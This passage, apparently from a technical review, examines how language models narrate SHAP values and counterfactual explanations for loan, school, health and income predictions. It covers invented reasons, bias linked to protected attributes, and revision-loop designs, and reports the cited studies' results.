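Narration may also hide the fact that a prediction model is receiving inputs unlike its training data. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave such inputs to a model of household electricity use and had language models narrate the resulting forecasts. Other language models, standing in for lay readers, then had to flag the unreliable forecasts, and they appeared to do this less well when they had the narration. Lukassen and colleagues attribute this to rationalisation, meaning that the narration made suspicious inputs seem reasonable. No people took part, so this is only indirect evidence about human readers.

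A plausible false explanation can hide a questionable decision rule as well as a faulty model. In the student data, a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to place a student in remedial classes. For students whose top three features all pointed towards passing, a faithful letter would say that these features lowered the predicted risk, but that it was still above 10%. A student or parent could reasonably object that 10% is a very low threshold. The only thing they can dispute in the letter about past challenges is a failure that never happened, so they may use their appeal to try to correct an accurate school record.

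## What do narrators add that the explanation never said?

A narration can report every value, direction and rank correctly and still contain claims that its table doesn't. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether a football team will win the Man of the Match award. The SHAP table shows that the team's many fouls lowered its predicted chance. The narrator adds a reason, "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football", which the researchers call an assumption.

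The table contains no reasons, so a program can't check this reason against the table. The reason may well be true of football, but it still might not be why the model learned the pattern. Perhaps losing teams commit more fouls and the award usually goes to the winning side. Fouls would then lower the model's prediction even if nobody minded aggressive play, and the SHAP value could be the same.

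The word "because" turns a statement about a model into a causal claim about the world. A coach who reads the sentence might conclude that fewer fouls would win more awards, but the table only shows which features moved the model's prediction.

Narrations with perfect scores also contain added reasons. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the German Credit letter about the 48-month loan scores 100% for values, directions and order. Yet it tells the applicant that a low checking balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments over time". The prediction came from a random forest, which cannot have concerns, and nothing in the table explains why a low balance should matter.

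### Reasons on request

Narrators often add reasons because developers ask for them. Burton and colleagues wanted only a summary of the numbers, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues went beyond that to use the world knowledge in large language models. In their prompt, Van den Bulck and colleagues ask which features mattered most "and why".

Cedro and Martens provide the theory behind such requests. They cite the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who argued that merely reciting earlier events may explain nothing, and that a narrative must include events that are causally relevant to the outcome. Their own rule is that a narrative should identify the causes of the system's prediction. Strictly, that asks only for causes inside the model, such as one factor outweighing another. But they measure it by counting 19 causal expressions, such as "due to" and "therefore":

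$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{\text{CER}^2}$$

Here CER is the share of causal expressions in the text, and $r$ describes how quickly the text becomes predictable as a reader moves through it. A lower score means a stronger narrative, and doubling CER cuts the score to a quarter if $r$ stays the same. The measure counts a causal expression about the model's arithmetic the same as one about unpopular aggressive play.

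The best argument for adding reasons is that readers want to know why a feature mattered and will probably guess if the text doesn't say. A strict summary can't stop them from guessing, but it keeps the lender from endorsing a guess. In a letter, an added reason looks as official as the numbers around it, though only the numbers come from the explanation.

It is also easy to find reasons for an effect in either direction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that one could argue either way about whether an active social life helps a student's grades. In the fouls example, aggression counts against a team, but another reason in the same paper is that many shots at goal are a sign of "a more aggressive and dominant performance". If it would have been just as easy to justify the opposite effect, the reader learns little from the reason given. A data scientist who knows the subject can treat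 the reasons as suggestions, but most loan applicants can't, so a strict summary seems the better choice for a letter about a refused loan.

### Scoring reasons by how predictable they are

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score added reasons automatically by their perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, the formula is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

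where $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/90, the perplexity is 90. The idea was that unreasonable claims would be harder to predict and so score higher. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". The researchers scored each reason as a separate sentence, since a strange claim may look natural in the narration that led to it.

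In a first test, they took 50 reasons at random from narrations and rewrote each one to sound less reasonable. Three turned out to be facts about the data, not reasons. Rewriting raised perplexity for 42 of the remaining 47 and lowered it slightly for the other five.

The inverted tables were a more realistic test because the narrators had to find their own reasons for nonsensical effects. Perplexity fell for two narrators, probably because they looked for reasons that sounded sensible, and it didn't rise consistently for the other two. The table shows the lowest and highest averages from four runs, as scored by Llama 3 8B.

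| Writer | Perplexity of reasons, ordinary tables | Change with inverted tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95–103 | −7 to +13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84–88 | −1 to +14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85–93 | −18 to −12 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 74–85 | −16 to −4 |
| The researchers | 85–92 | not tested |

Writing style also affects the score. With ordinary tables, GPT-4o's reasons scored about 20 points higher than Mistral Large 2's. Turning the tables into nonsense never changed a score by that much. Cedro and Martens give a clearer example. Their repetitive description of a credit prediction has a perplexity of 4.65 and their narrative of the same prediction has 15.10, a difference unrelated to which one is true.

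He and Martens repeated the perplexity test in a pilot experiment, found negligible differences between first drafts and revised narrations, and dropped the test. Their revisions were meant to correct ranks, directions and values, so the reasons in the narrations may not have improved much anyway. A more basic limitation is that perplexity measures how familiar a claim sounds, so a popular misconception would score better than a correct but surprising reason.

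### Checking reasons against evidence

Another approach is to check whether the narrator's evidence supports the reason it gives. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14,922 explanations, written by three small language models, of unusual days in college students' phone and activity data. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received each explanation with the data behind it and answered 16 yes-or-no questions using only those data. Each "yes" means that the explanation claims more than the data justify, and the score is the share of questions answered "yes".

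The models often described the unusual day correctly but attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough support. Giving them more data didn't reliably reduce the problem. These explanations weren't based on a SHAP table, so models don't add unsupported causes only when they narrate SHAP values.

The same questions could work for SHAP narrations. The sentence about fouls names a cause that the table doesn't support, treats an association as a cause, and introduces a mechanism that nobody observed. That would be three "yes" answers out of 16, a score of only 0.19. Four of the questions concern the order of events, which a SHAP table doesn't contain, so a developer should look at the causal questions separately.

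This check still depends on judgement. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations and agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all. The check also can't separate true reasons from false ones. A SHAP table contains no reasons, so a strict judge would flag nearly all the reasons a narrator adds. That suits a lender that wants strict summaries, but not one that wants to keep the good reasons.

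Finding the good reasons requires evidence from outside the table. *NEURON* (2026) presents a clinical system that grounds its narratives of SHAP values in retrieved text. The narratives covered about 94% of the total attribution, which shows that they mentioned the main features but not that a source supported each reason. Even a good source on attitudes to aggressive play wouldn't show why this model learned to count fouls against a team. It would take a lot of work, but an analyst could investigate that one reason by comparing teams that scored the same number of goals, to see whether those with more fouls still won fewer awards.

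### Poor health as an invented cause

Some narrations in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues attributed outcomes to something the prediction model had never used. The researchers had trained their models without protected attributes, such as sex, age, race or health, and said so in every prompt. But GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students whose health was fair or worse, compared with 2% of its letters to healthier students. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome. It told one student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school".

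Unlike the reason about aggressive play, this claim is easy to check against the model, because health isn't one of the model's inputs. The usual accuracy scores still don't detect the problem. In this study, value accuracy even counts the health rating as correct because it matches the student's record. The researchers found these cases by separately recording every protected attribute that a letter mentioned.

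### Separating the label from the record

Two groups' letters can differ for reasons other than group membership. Students in poor health may also have different grades or absences, and the narrator could be reacting to those. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore had each narrator write letters under three conditions. The prompt either disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or gave a false value for one, such as "white" for a Black applicant, while leaving the rest of the record unchanged.

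The design allows five comparisons. The table shows them for a disclaimer that Claude Sonnet 4.6 added to some law school rejections. The disclaimer told applicants that "your gender and race played no role in this decision".

| Letters compared | What a difference would point to | Letters with the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white and white applicants, race disclosed | the label, the record or both | 38% and 12% |
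| Non-white and white applicants, race withheld | the record | 8% and 0% |
| The same non-white applicants, race disclosed and withheld | disclosing the label | 38% and 8% |
| The same non-white applicants, labelled correctly and as white | the value of the label | 38% and 10% |
| Non-white applicants labelled as white, and white applicants | the record, when a label is visible | 10% and 12% |

The 0% follows from the study's figures for men, women and non-white applicants. A few disclaimers remain when race is withheld, probably because the prompt still states that the model didn't use gender or race. The main result is the fall from 38% to 10% when only the label changes. Non-white applicants also had a higher predicted risk of failing the bar exam, but that predicted risk stayed the same under the false label, so it can't explain the fall.

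The result was the same for health. GPT-4o mini's mentions of health rose from 2% to 44% when the researchers relabelled students in good health as having bad health, and disappeared when they relabelled students in poor health as having very good health.

The design can also show when a gender label is not responsible for a difference. In the law school letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned undergraduate grades in 54% of women's letters but only 13% of letters to men it had been told were women. The difference came from the applicants' records, because women more often had grades above the average for accepted applicants and narrators were more likely to mention good grades. Van den Bulck and colleagues consider such differences potentially legitimate, because the letter reflects the person's strengths.

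### Disclaimers that take up space

The disclaimer goes further than the prompt, which states only that the prediction didn't use gender and race. The letter tells the applicant that these attributes "played no role in this decision". Race can still influence a model trained without it, through other features, so the stronger claim needs a separate test.

Disclaimers also take up part of a 250-word letter. These letters always covered the top three features, but the law school records contain three others that a letter could mention. Across the 50 letters to non-white applicants, mentions of the other three fell from 42 when race was withheld to 22 when it was disclosed.

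Non-white applicants got less explanation when their race was disclosed to the narrator, and disclaimers probably explain only part of the difference. On average, letters with a disclaimer mentioned about 0.4 fewer of these features than letters without one. Disclosing race added 15 disclaimers, which at that rate would account for about 6 of the 20 lost mentions.

### A change of tone

A protected attribute can affect a letter that never mentions it. To measure tone, Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive and negative words from a standard list:

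$$S = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} - n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

The score runs from −1, if all the counted words are negative, to 1, if all are positive. GPT-4.1's letters to students averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, their average fell to 0.36, and when they withheld the students' sex, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Age had a similar effect in GPT-4o mini's credit letters. The average for applicants aged 30 or over fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25.

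These shifts are small. In a letter with 25 counted words, replacing one positive word with a negative one lowers the score by 0.08. The score is also a crude measure of how discouraging a letter sounds, because its word list comes from research on product reviews and treats "risk" as negative even where the word only names the predicted outcome in a credit letter. That doesn't explain the differences above, since the compared letters concern the same kind of decision. The study didn't test whether recipients would notice the shifts.

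Gender labels don't explain every difference in tone. Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's credit records even when the prompt labelled the women as men (a tone score of 0.03, against 0.12 for actual men). Women in the sample more often had a negative checking balance, which the model tended to describe harshly, in one case as "a red flag". Van den Bulck and colleagues think this accounts for part of the gap, but most of it remains unexplained.

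## Can errors be prevented or repaired before anyone reads them?

A developer can limit what the narrator is able to write, or let it write freely and correct the draft before sending it. The strictest limit is a fixed template, which needs no language model at all. For the loan applicant, a program would sort the features by absolute SHAP value, copy each value from the record and choose "raised" or "lowered" from the sign:

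> The model estimates your risk of default at *70*%. *The length of your loan (48 months)* had the largest effect and *raised* the risk. *Your checking account balance (low)* had the next largest effect and also *raised* the risk.

The program fills in only the words in italics. If it works correctly, the letter can't contain a wrong value, direction, order or probability. The program also can't add a reason or change the letter's tone according to the applicant's sex. The developer can test the program once instead of checking every letter, but a mistake in the code affects every letter. If someone mixes up the SHAP values for default and repayment, all the applicants will read that their strengths were weaknesses.

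Templates handle unusual results badly. This one would use its usual wording to report that a "critical" credit history lowered the risk, and the applicant might think that was a misprint. Someone also has to write a phrase in advance for each feature and each special case, such as two features with nearly equal effects.

In a looser design, the narrator writes the sentences but leaves slots for code to fill with facts. The narrator might write "The {duration} length of your loan {duration effect} your risk most", and the code would insert "48-month" and "raised". The code can also check that every slot appears once and in the right order. This protects the facts that standard accuracy scores measure, but not the words around them. In "Unfortunately, your credit history lowered your risk", the verb is correct, but "unfortunately" wrongly suggests that the effect was bad. Van den Bulck and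 colleagues measured errors only in free text, so their results don't show how often a narrator would put misleading words around a correctly filled slot.

### What a better prompt can do

A detailed prompt leaves the narrator free to write anything and relies on it to follow instructions. In experiments by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, narrators got the direction of a feature's effect wrong more often with a short prompt than with a long one that contained the same data but explained SHAP and the task in more detail. The long prompt consistently did better, so He and Martens adopted it for their own work.

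The comparison doesn't show which instructions helped, because the two prompts differed in several ways and the researchers had found their rules by trial and error. Leaving information out of the prompt probably also prevents some errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues considered supplying the full SHAP table but, for brevity, included only the four features that the narration had to cover. This also makes it hard for a narrator to rank the fifth feature first, since the prompt doesn't include that feature's SHAP value.

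Even a good prompt isn't enough for letters that nobody will check. About 30 of the 100 narrations that DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote with the long prompt still contained an error.

### A draft goes back for revision

He and Martens built a system that checks each draft and returns it to the narrator with feedback. It has up to four components, which they call agents:

- The Narrator writes the text. For a revision, it receives its original instructions, its previous version and the feedback, and must leave alone anything that the feedback doesn't mention.
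- The Faithful Evaluator combines an extraction model with a program that compares the extracted ranks, signs and values with the SHAP table. It reports which features have errors and of what type, but not the correct entries.
- The Faithful Critic looks up the correct entries and writes instructions for fixing each error. A program does this. In one version, a language model then condenses the instructions.
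- The Coherence Agent is a language model that looks for awkward transitions and contradictions in the text. It doesn't receive the SHAP table.

Suppose the narrator had written this about the loan applicant:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 70%. Your low checking account balance raised it most, followed by the 36-month length of the loan. Your savings also raised it, and your credit history, recorded as "critical", raised it slightly because past problems tend to recur.

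The feedback would cover three features.

| Feature | The evaluator reports | The critic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | errors in rank and value | move it to first place, change 36 to 48 |
| Checking account balance | error in rank | move it to second place |
| Credit history | error in sign | change its effect from raising to lowering |

The narrator might then return this version:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 70%. The loan's 48-month term raised it most, followed by your low checking account balance. Your savings also raised it, but your credit history, recorded as "critical", lowered it slightly because you have managed several loans before.

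All ranks, signs and values now match, so the evaluator would report that the text is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". But the narrator had to replace its reason for credit history's effect, because the old one no longer fitted the corrected direction, and the table supports neither reason. The extraction model lists the reasons it finds, but the program doesn't use them when it writes the feedback.

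### Five designs and 100 drafts

He and Martens tested five combinations of these agents on 20 predictions from each of five datasets, ten for each actual outcome. Every test started from the same 100 drafts by DeepSeek-V3-0324, and a single language model was then used for every role that needed one. Combinations without the Coherence Agent stopped revising a narration once the evaluator found no errors, or after two revisions. Those with the Coherence Agent revised every narration twice, even if it had already passed.

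The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Design | Agents besides the Narrator | Faulty drafts | Faulty after one revision | Faulty after two | Final rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | evaluator | 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.990 |
| Critic | evaluator, critic with language model | 30 | 13 | 9 | 0.960 |
| Critic-Rule | evaluator, critic without language model | 30 | 10 | 8 | 0.960 |
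| Coherent | as Critic, plus Coherence Agent | 30 | 20 | 28 | 0.860 |
| Coherent-Rule | as Critic-Rule, plus Coherence Agent | 30 | 22 | 25 | 0.878 |

Rank accuracy started at 0.905, so the first three designs improved it and the two with the Coherence Agent made it worse.

The loop removes many of the plausible but false claims that prompts fail to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the revisions largely eliminated the errors caused by counterintuitive effects. This makes sense because the program compares signs without relying on assumptions about students or borrowers.

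Claude did best with the least informative feedback, which was the evaluator's vague report alone. The critic's more detailed instructions were sometimes too narrow. For the student narration that introduced its least important feature with "most critically", the critic told the narrator to move sentences that were already in the right place and to change nothing else, so the text stayed the same. With only the evaluator's report, the narrator could fix the wording, and in a football narration it replaced a string of similar adverbs with phrases such as "the second most impactful factor".

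The gap between 3 and 9 faulty narrations also exaggerates the difference between the designs. He and Martens read the narrations that the evaluator still flagged and found some arguably correct. They concluded that the Basic, Critic and Critic-Rule designs were about equally good for Claude.

Other models needed explicit instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ended with 14 faulty narrations in the Basic design and 5 in the Critic design. Ten of the 14 remained because the feedback identified an error without giving the correct entry. Claude had the same problem once, when the evaluator flagged the value for a loan applicant's savings as wrong and the narrator never found the right one, although the table was in its prompt. The program that writes the critic's instructions already has the correct entries, and the critic did about as well without a language model as with one, so a developer can supply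 these entries with almost no extra computation.

In a test of the Critic-Rule design with up to nine revisions, most models made nearly all their progress in the first two, though Llama 3.3 70B needed six. At the end, the evaluators still flagged 27 narrations across the five models, but the researchers judged 23 of these to be false alarms.

The quality of the first draft mattered more for some models. GPT-5's final rank accuracy was 0.960 when it started from the best set of drafts and 0.865 when it started from the worst. Longer explanations, which covered eight features instead of four, were also harder to repair. Their final rank accuracy ranged from 0.80 for Llama to 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

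### When smoother text is less accurate

The Coherence Agent lowered rank accuracy on three datasets in the Coherent design and on four in the Coherent-Rule design. For example, one loan narration described an unfavourable factor (the applicant's other instalment plans) between two favourable ones. The agent recommended moving the instalment plans to the end because they interrupted "the flow of positive factors". That makes the narration easier to read, but a reader who takes the order of mention as the order of importance gets the wrong ranking. In other cases, the agent suggested reversing an effect so that it agreed with common sense.

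Some of its suggestions were useful. It flagged a narration that described a feature as the most influential and then described its effect as slight. In a diabetes narration, it added "paradoxically" to a sentence about a patient whose relatively young age had raised the predicted risk. The added word makes clear that the surprising direction isn't a misprint, which is hard to do with a template.

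Revising a sentence for coherence can also make it overstate the evidence. According to one draft, a student's perfect attendance had counted slightly against them and "may signal other unmeasured factors". The Coherence Agent's version dropped "slightly" and stated as fact that the model associates zero absences with unmeasured risk factors. The SHAP table contained no such association, and neither version of the reason affects the accuracy score.

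The experiment's setup may account for part of the damage. The 70 drafts that had already passed the check also went through two more rewrites. In the Coherent design, the number of faulty narrations fell to 20 and then rose to 28. A program that kept the latest version to pass the check would have avoided that rise.

### Voting among extraction models

False alarms from a single extraction model cause unnecessary revisions. To reduce them, He and Martens had all five language models read each narration and took the most common answer for each rank, sign and value. They discarded a model's vote if its feature names differed from the others'. The table shows how many narrations were faulty after two revisions, with one extraction model and with voting.

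| Model in the other roles | Basic | Critic | Critic-Rule | Coherent | Coherent-Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 6 | 8 / 6 | 28 / 23 | 25 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 25 / 17 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 / 15 | 5 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 21 / 23 | 24 / 32 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 / 7 | 8 / 3 | 5 / 8 | 47 / 40 | 41 / 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 / 15 | 13 / 7 | 12 / 8 | 28 / 26 | 35 / 27 |

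Voting lowered the error count in 19 of the 25 combinations, but it didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in any design. He and Martens examined 18 extraction mistakes that remained in Claude's narrations after voting. In ten of them, two of the five models were right but were outvoted. In four, only one model was right, and in the other four none was. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the most accurate of the five, was right in 13 of the 18 cases but was outvoted each time. The researchers suggest excluding weak models from the vote or querying DeepSeek several times.

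The improvement elsewhere is hard to interpret because voting changed both the feedback and the final score. A drop from 21 faulty narrations to 7 could mean that the narrator wrote better texts, that the committee raised fewer false alarms about similar texts, or both.

Neither version costs much. Across all models and designs, He and Martens spent about €18 on 2,500 narrations with a single extraction model and €50 on the same number with voting, or roughly 0.7 and 2 cents per narration. Claude, the most expensive model, cost about 2 cents per narration without voting.

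### Nobody read the narrations that passed

The same evaluator guides the revisions and judges whether they succeeded. An independent check would require a person, or at least a language model outside the loop, to read the finished texts. In their study, He and Martens read only the narrations that the evaluator still flagged. Checking the rest for their best design would have meant reading 97 texts of about ten sentences each.

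The loop also gives a missed error several chances to pass. Suppose the evaluator overlooks a particular mistake 5% of the time and the narrator never corrects it. The evaluator reads the draft and both revisions, and one clean report is enough to end the process. If the readings are independent, the chance that the faulty text passes is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

The readings probably aren't fully independent, since a model may misread similar sentences in the same way each time. But the example shows why an error rate that is low in a single test may be higher inside a loop. The fall from 30 faulty narrations to 3 is still good evidence that revision works, because the researchers could see the narrator correcting real mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that only three faulty narrations remained.

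Errors in the SHAP table can't trigger a revision, and the loop may spread them. For example, if the table was wrong about the student without family support, the draft that contradicted it was right by accident, and the system would have replaced a true statement with a false one.

### Choosing the evidence before wording it

Another way to limit mistakes is to decide what the text should cover before the narrator writes it. XstrAI, the system described in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, begins with a fixed record of the prediction, the SHAP values, the meaning of each feature, and restrictions such as a ban on causal claims. A language model called the Framer then plans the order, tone and warnings for patients, clinicians or data scientists. The Narrator writes the text, and a Reviewer accepts it or sends it back, at most twice, to the Framer or the Narrator, depending on which caused the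 problem.

The Reviewer can catch errors that span several sentences. One patient's narration listed hypertension and gender under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, although both had lowered the predicted risk. The Reviewer's feedback to the Narrator was to separate the factors that raised the risk from those that lowered it.

Unlike the evaluation by He and Martens, the evaluation of XstrAI scored the finished texts with separate extractors, a set of rules and GPT-5.4 mini, that took no part in the revisions. When GPT-5.4 mini was the extractor, XstrAI's texts for clinicians and data scientists scored 100% for directions and about 99% for order, but its texts for patients scored 69.8% for directions and 78.9% for order. A language model told to write for a patient in a single prompt, with no revision, got about 99% of the directions right.

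The lower score for order is partly deliberate, because XstrAI moves factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.6 places and moves the others down. The reordering may be helpful, but a patient who isn't told about it could conclude that weight mattered most to the model. The study doesn't explain the missing directions. Some may be reversals, while others may come from gentle wording that gives no clear direction, which patients would also have trouble interpreting.

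Three LLM judges ranked XstrAI's patient narrations first among those of 14 systems, even though XstrAI had the lowest scores for direction and order under GPT-5.4 mini. The judges were assessing which text suited a patient best. A developer who used this ranking to select a system would unknowingly choose tone over accuracy.

The comparison also suggests that some narrators may not need a revision loop. Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on a single workstation, was given the fixed record and one general prompt. GPT-5.4 mini found no errors in the values, directions or order in Qwen3.6's narrations, so a loop could not have improved the results on these measures. The task may have been easier than writing a letter to a patient, because a general narration can repeat the signed SHAP values instead of putting them into everyday words.

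*MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of evidence to an algorithm. The system first builds a small decision tree that imitates the classifier near one input. It then extracts from the tree the rule that led to the prediction and the changes that would alter that prediction. A Translator turns this material into text, and a Simplifier rewrites the text for people who don't know machine learning. When the researchers replaced the Translator's language model with a program that joined the tree's conditions into a sentence, the final explanation of a flower's classification was very similar. The step that must state the rule exactly can therefore use a template instead of a language model.

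But the Simplifier removes some of that exactness. In the flower example, it changed "petal length (cm) is greater than 2.26" to "high". It also added that the measurements strongly matched what is typical of the species, a comparison the rule didn't contain. In a survey of 25 people, the simplified explanations scored higher than the originals for simplicity (4.4 against 2.8 out of 5) but slightly lower for completeness (3.1 against 3.4). Serafim and colleagues didn't measure whether the simplified texts still matched the rules.

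MAINLE is also slower than a template, and in its sample conversation the user is told to wait up to two minutes. The decision tree is another risk because it only approximates the classifier, and the Simplifier receives no information about the classifier itself. In one conversation, the Simplifier treated the classifier as if it were the decision tree. Serafim and colleagues warn that the explanation may be wrong if the tree doesn't represent the classifier accurately, and they advise against using systems built on language models where safety is critical.

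## What goes wrong when a counterfactual becomes advice?

A SHAP table shows the refused loan applicant what raised the predicted risk, while a counterfactual shows an application that the model would have accepted. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 50% or more. A program looks for small changes that would bring the applicant below 50%, and finds that a 24-month loan and higher savings would together be enough. The table below gives the model's predictions, invented for this example, with the rest of the application unchanged.

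| Loan duration | Savings | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | low | 70% | refused |
| 24 months | low | 56% | refused |
| 48 months | higher | 61% | refused |
| 24 months | higher | 44% | accepted |

A faithful narration could read:

> The model would have accepted this application if the loan had run for 24 months and your savings had been higher.

Most applicants would take this as advice, and a narrator may well write it that way:

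> Choose a 24-month loan and build up your savings, and we will approve your application.

The first text describes a calculation that the lender can repeat. The second is a promise that holds only if the applicant can make both changes, nothing else in their record gets worse, and the lender still uses the same model when they reapply. Recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a better decision, depends on all of these conditions.

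The simplest mistake is to drop one of the two changes. An applicant who hears only about the 24-month loan will reapply with a predicted risk of 56% and be refused again. A narrator can also combine changes from different counterfactuals. Suppose the program returns a second counterfactual, a 36-month loan with a higher checking balance. Advice to take a 36-month loan and raise savings would take one change from each, and nobody has checked that combination against the model.

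Even if the narrator copies the counterfactual perfectly, there are other problems. On a loan of €4,800, halving the term raises the monthly repayment from €100 to €200 before interest, which the applicant may not be able to afford. Moving money from the checking account into savings would lower the checking balance, which already counted against the applicant, but the program held that balance fixed and so left out this effect. Saving enough could also take a year, and by then the lender may have retrained the model or changed the 50% limit.

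### Five records become a list of tips

Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, describe an early method for narrating several counterfactuals together. It has four steps:

1. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, returns up to five changed records that are close to the original but different from each other.
2. GPT-4o compares them with the original and lists "rules", such as that higher education leads to higher income.
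3. GPT-4o writes code that counts how many of the records follow each rule, and a computer runs the code.
4. GPT-4o writes advice in plain language, giving more weight to rules with higher counts.

The paper's main example is a married 41-year-old man with a school-level education. He does blue-collar work 30 hours a week for a private employer, and a classifier predicts that he earns less than $50,000 a year. DiCE found five records that the classifier placed above that amount.

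| Record | Changes from the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | professional school, 16 hours a week |
| 2 | divorced, professional occupation |
| 3 | bachelor's degree, 19 hours a week |
| 4 | self-employed, female |
| 5 | doctorate |

Only the doctorate changed the prediction by itself, but GPT-4o presented education, occupation, marital status and self-employment as separate factors. It told the man that divorced people have higher incomes "even with the same education and occupation", although the only divorced record also had a different occupation. It suggested self-employment without mentioning that the record also changed his sex. It also wrote that working more hours can help, although every change to his hours was a reduction.

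The counting step couldn't catch these mistakes because it counts each change separately. It correctly found one record with a divorce and one with a professional occupation, but it didn't track that these were the same record. A safer program would pass each counterfactual to the narrator as a unit and require the text to keep its changes together.

To test the method, Fredes and Vitrià gave GPT-4o the original record, the finished explanation and some information about the dataset, and asked it to write a record that would get the better prediction. If it could, the explanation presumably contained the necessary information. They tried this for 100 people with several prompts. The best result, 93%, came from five counterfactuals and a prompt with no sample answer. Adding a sample answer lowered this to 79%. A version that merged three separate explanations scored 72%. It found almost ten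 causes per person on average, but the final record used fewer than half of them.

These scores don't show that any single tip works. For the 41-year-old man, GPT-4o wrote a record with a bachelor's degree, a professional occupation and self-employment, which combines parts of three counterfactuals. That record passed, but a man who follows only one of the three tips can't rely on the result. GPT-4o could also have guessed that a degree and a professional job go with a high income, and the study didn't test what it would write without the explanation. Between 10% and 27% of the records it wrote were already in the public dataset, which may be coincidence or memorization.

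In their experiments, Fredes and Vitrià let DiCE change any feature, including sex, though the program can hold chosen features fixed. They left to future work the question of whether people could follow the advice.

### Do several drafts help?

In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) tried to make small language models better at narrating a single counterfactual. A small model wrote three drafts. A second model, the refiner, combined them into a final text, with the original and changed records as further input. Unlike the revision loops for SHAP narrations, this system has no program that reports errors to the narrator.

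The researchers trained the small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) by distillation, which means fine-tuning them on answers from a "teacher" model, in this case one with 32 billion parameters. Every answer had to list the changed features with their old and new values. The table shows the percentage of answers in which this whole list was correct, for predictions about income and survival on the Titanic.

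| Narrator | Income | Titanic |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32 billion parameters | 86.5 | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, 0.5 billion | 48.5 | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, 3 billion | 98.8 | 62.5 |
| Three drafts by the 0.5-billion model, refined by the 3-billion model | 98.0 | 78.0 |

Giorgi and colleagues emphasize that the refiner doubled the smallest model's score on the income data, but the 3-billion-parameter model did just as well there without drafts. On the Titanic data, the combination did better than either model alone. Fine-tuning made the larger difference, since without it the small models working alone all scored between 0% and 28%. The combined system used 62% less energy per explanation than the teacher.

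The score covers only the list. Giorgi and colleagues reasonably assume that mistakes in the list point to mistakes in the text, but a correct list doesn't guarantee correct advice. A narrator can list both changes for the loan applicant and then write that only the shorter loan matters.

In the paper's example, the changes that raised a person's predicted income included occupation, marital status and race. One draft wrongly attributed the increase to age, which hadn't changed. The refiner removed that mistake, but it also described occupation as the main cause and wrote that marriage added financial stability. The counterfactual shows only that all the changes together altered the prediction. It doesn't rank them, and agreement between two drafts by the same model is poor evidence for a ranking. Someone could test whether race mattered by undoing that one change and running the classifier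 again.

In a survey of 15 people, the refined narrations and the teacher's both averaged 4.4 out of 5 for overall clarity and coherence, while the smallest model's single-draft narrations averaged 3.0. The survey didn't test whether readers knew they would need to make all the changes.

### A good explanation can be bad advice

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still describe a change that nobody should make. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives the example of a young, overweight patient whose predicted risk of diabetes would fall if they exercised less. This is valuable as an explanation because it exposes a strange pattern in the model, but following it as advice could harm the patient.

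Their guidelines therefore add several checks before a counterfactual reaches the reader. The search may change only features that a patient can influence, and fixed rules reject illogical results. A language model then judges whether the remaining suggestions are practical for the patient. This last check matters because some patients may be unable to change a feature that most people can. Exercise usually counts as changeable, but Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that intensive running could be dangerous for an 80-year-old with a heart condition.

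Filtering counterfactuals makes the advice safer but hides some of what the model has learned. If the developer deletes the suggestion to exercise less, neither the patient nor the doctor will see that the model's prediction improves with less exercise. The developer should keep the rejected counterfactuals for whoever audits the model.

Bhattacharya and colleagues followed these guidelines in a chatbot that combines GPT-4 Turbo, DiCE and a neural network that predicts the risk of heart disease. Users can ask why the risk is high and what would lower it, and they can reject a suggestion and ask for another. Of 34 participants, 32 found out how a sample patient could lower their risk, in about three minutes. The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the study's three tasks than the 14 who hadn't. Of the experienced users, 65% also used the charts beside the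 chat to check the advice, compared with 29% of the newcomers.

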